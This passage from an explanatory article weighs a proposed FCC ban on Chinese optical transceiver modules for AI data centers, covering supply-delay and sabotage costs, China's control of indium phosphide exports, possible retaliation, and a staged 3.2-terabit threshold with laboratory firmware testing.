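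John Miller of ITI told Reuters that a ban could "grind" data center construction "to a halt", leaving expensive AI chips idle with nothing to connect them. If a shortage delayed 20 training sites by six months, and each wasted $2.7 million a day as in the earlier example, the idle chips alone would cost about $10 billion.

Now suppose the ban is meant to prevent an attack that would stop 20 sites for three days. If the sites only trained models, the attack would waste about $160 million of chip time, so the ban would cost more than it saved even if the attack were otherwise certain. If each site instead served 10,000 businesses that would each lose $5,000 an hour, the attack would cost $72 billion. The ban would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the attack by at least 14 percentage points.

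Miller's warning is most convincing if the ban covers most of what buyers want. The FCC usually lets companies keep selling models that already have approval, so supplies would not stop immediately. But Cignal AI expects frequent revisions to today's 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules, and thinks each revision would count as a new model. Exempting minor revisions would disrupt supply less at first, but it would also weaken the protection, because a revision can include new firmware. Schuman warns that buyers may also rush to stock up before a ban, which would put more Chinese modules into American data centers in the short run.

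### The threat to indium phosphide

The lasers in fast transceivers use indium phosphide, a semiconductor that produces light much more efficiently than silicon does. According to one of Reuters' sources, US companies warned the White House that China could ban exports of indium phosphide. American manufacturers would then struggle to make the modules meant to replace the Chinese ones. According to the website Rallies, China has controlled these exports since February 2025, and Coherent's chief executive raised licensing delays during a trade visit in June 2026.

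Such a ban would also hurt China, whose module makers depend on lasers from Coherent and Lumentum. Cignal AI calls the situation "mutually assured destruction". The risk of that harm may deter Beijing now, but it would be a weaker deterrent after an American ban, because Chinese companies would have fewer American sales left to protect.

China has already retaliated, or threatened to, over other US restrictions. In August it tightened export controls on drones and sanctioned some American companies, according to *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. BGR's *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers* reports that in November China threatened countermeasures over an FCC rule on access to phone numbers. Neither case involved indium phosphide, so they are better evidence that China would respond than of how it would respond.

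### The premises behind each conclusion

Supporters and opponents of the ban disagree about the facts at four points.

| Question | What supporters need to be true | What opponents need to be true | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a manufacturer disable many links at once? | Hidden code or an update could reach many sites | Isolation and staged updates would prevent it, or operators could recover quickly | An attack on current modules in a laboratory, and a recovery drill at a real site |
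| Would buyers diversify without a rule? | They would keep choosing the cheapest supplier | They would switch as other factories grew, or have no need to | Their first large orders for 3.2-terabit modules |
| How soon could other suppliers replace Chinese ones? | Within a few years, if a ban guaranteed them customers | Too slowly to avoid long delays | Yearly capacity plans from manufacturers, checked against signed orders |
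| What would China do? | It might cut off supplies in a crisis even without a ban | The ban itself would provoke a damaging cutoff | Stocks of indium phosphide outside China, and the time needed to open new plants |

An official can accept some of the supporters' premises without accepting the FCC's remedy. One who believes in the sabotage risk but expects other suppliers to take many years to replace Chinese ones would have reason to prefer firmware tests and larger stocks of spare modules. If an official doubts the sabotage risk but expects a wartime cutoff, they might want a ban, or they might prefer a subsidy for non-Chinese factories, which would add capacity without removing any.

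How urgently officials need to act also depends on where the danger lies. If the danger is in the installed modules, officials have time to test them before choosing a stricter measure, because operators can unplug them later. If the danger is the lack of other factories, waiting makes it worse even when every module passes its tests, since each year of large orders helps the Chinese suppliers expand.

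The 3.2-terabit proposal would give the FCC time to learn more before most of the costs began. The FCC could announce the threshold now and set a review for early 2028, when production is due to increase. Before then, it could require a laboratory to attack a sample of modules and ask manufacturers to report how many they can make outside China. If capacity outside China were still far too small, the FCC could postpone the ban. If the laboratory disabled modules through an ordinary update, the FCC could extend the ban to slower modules.
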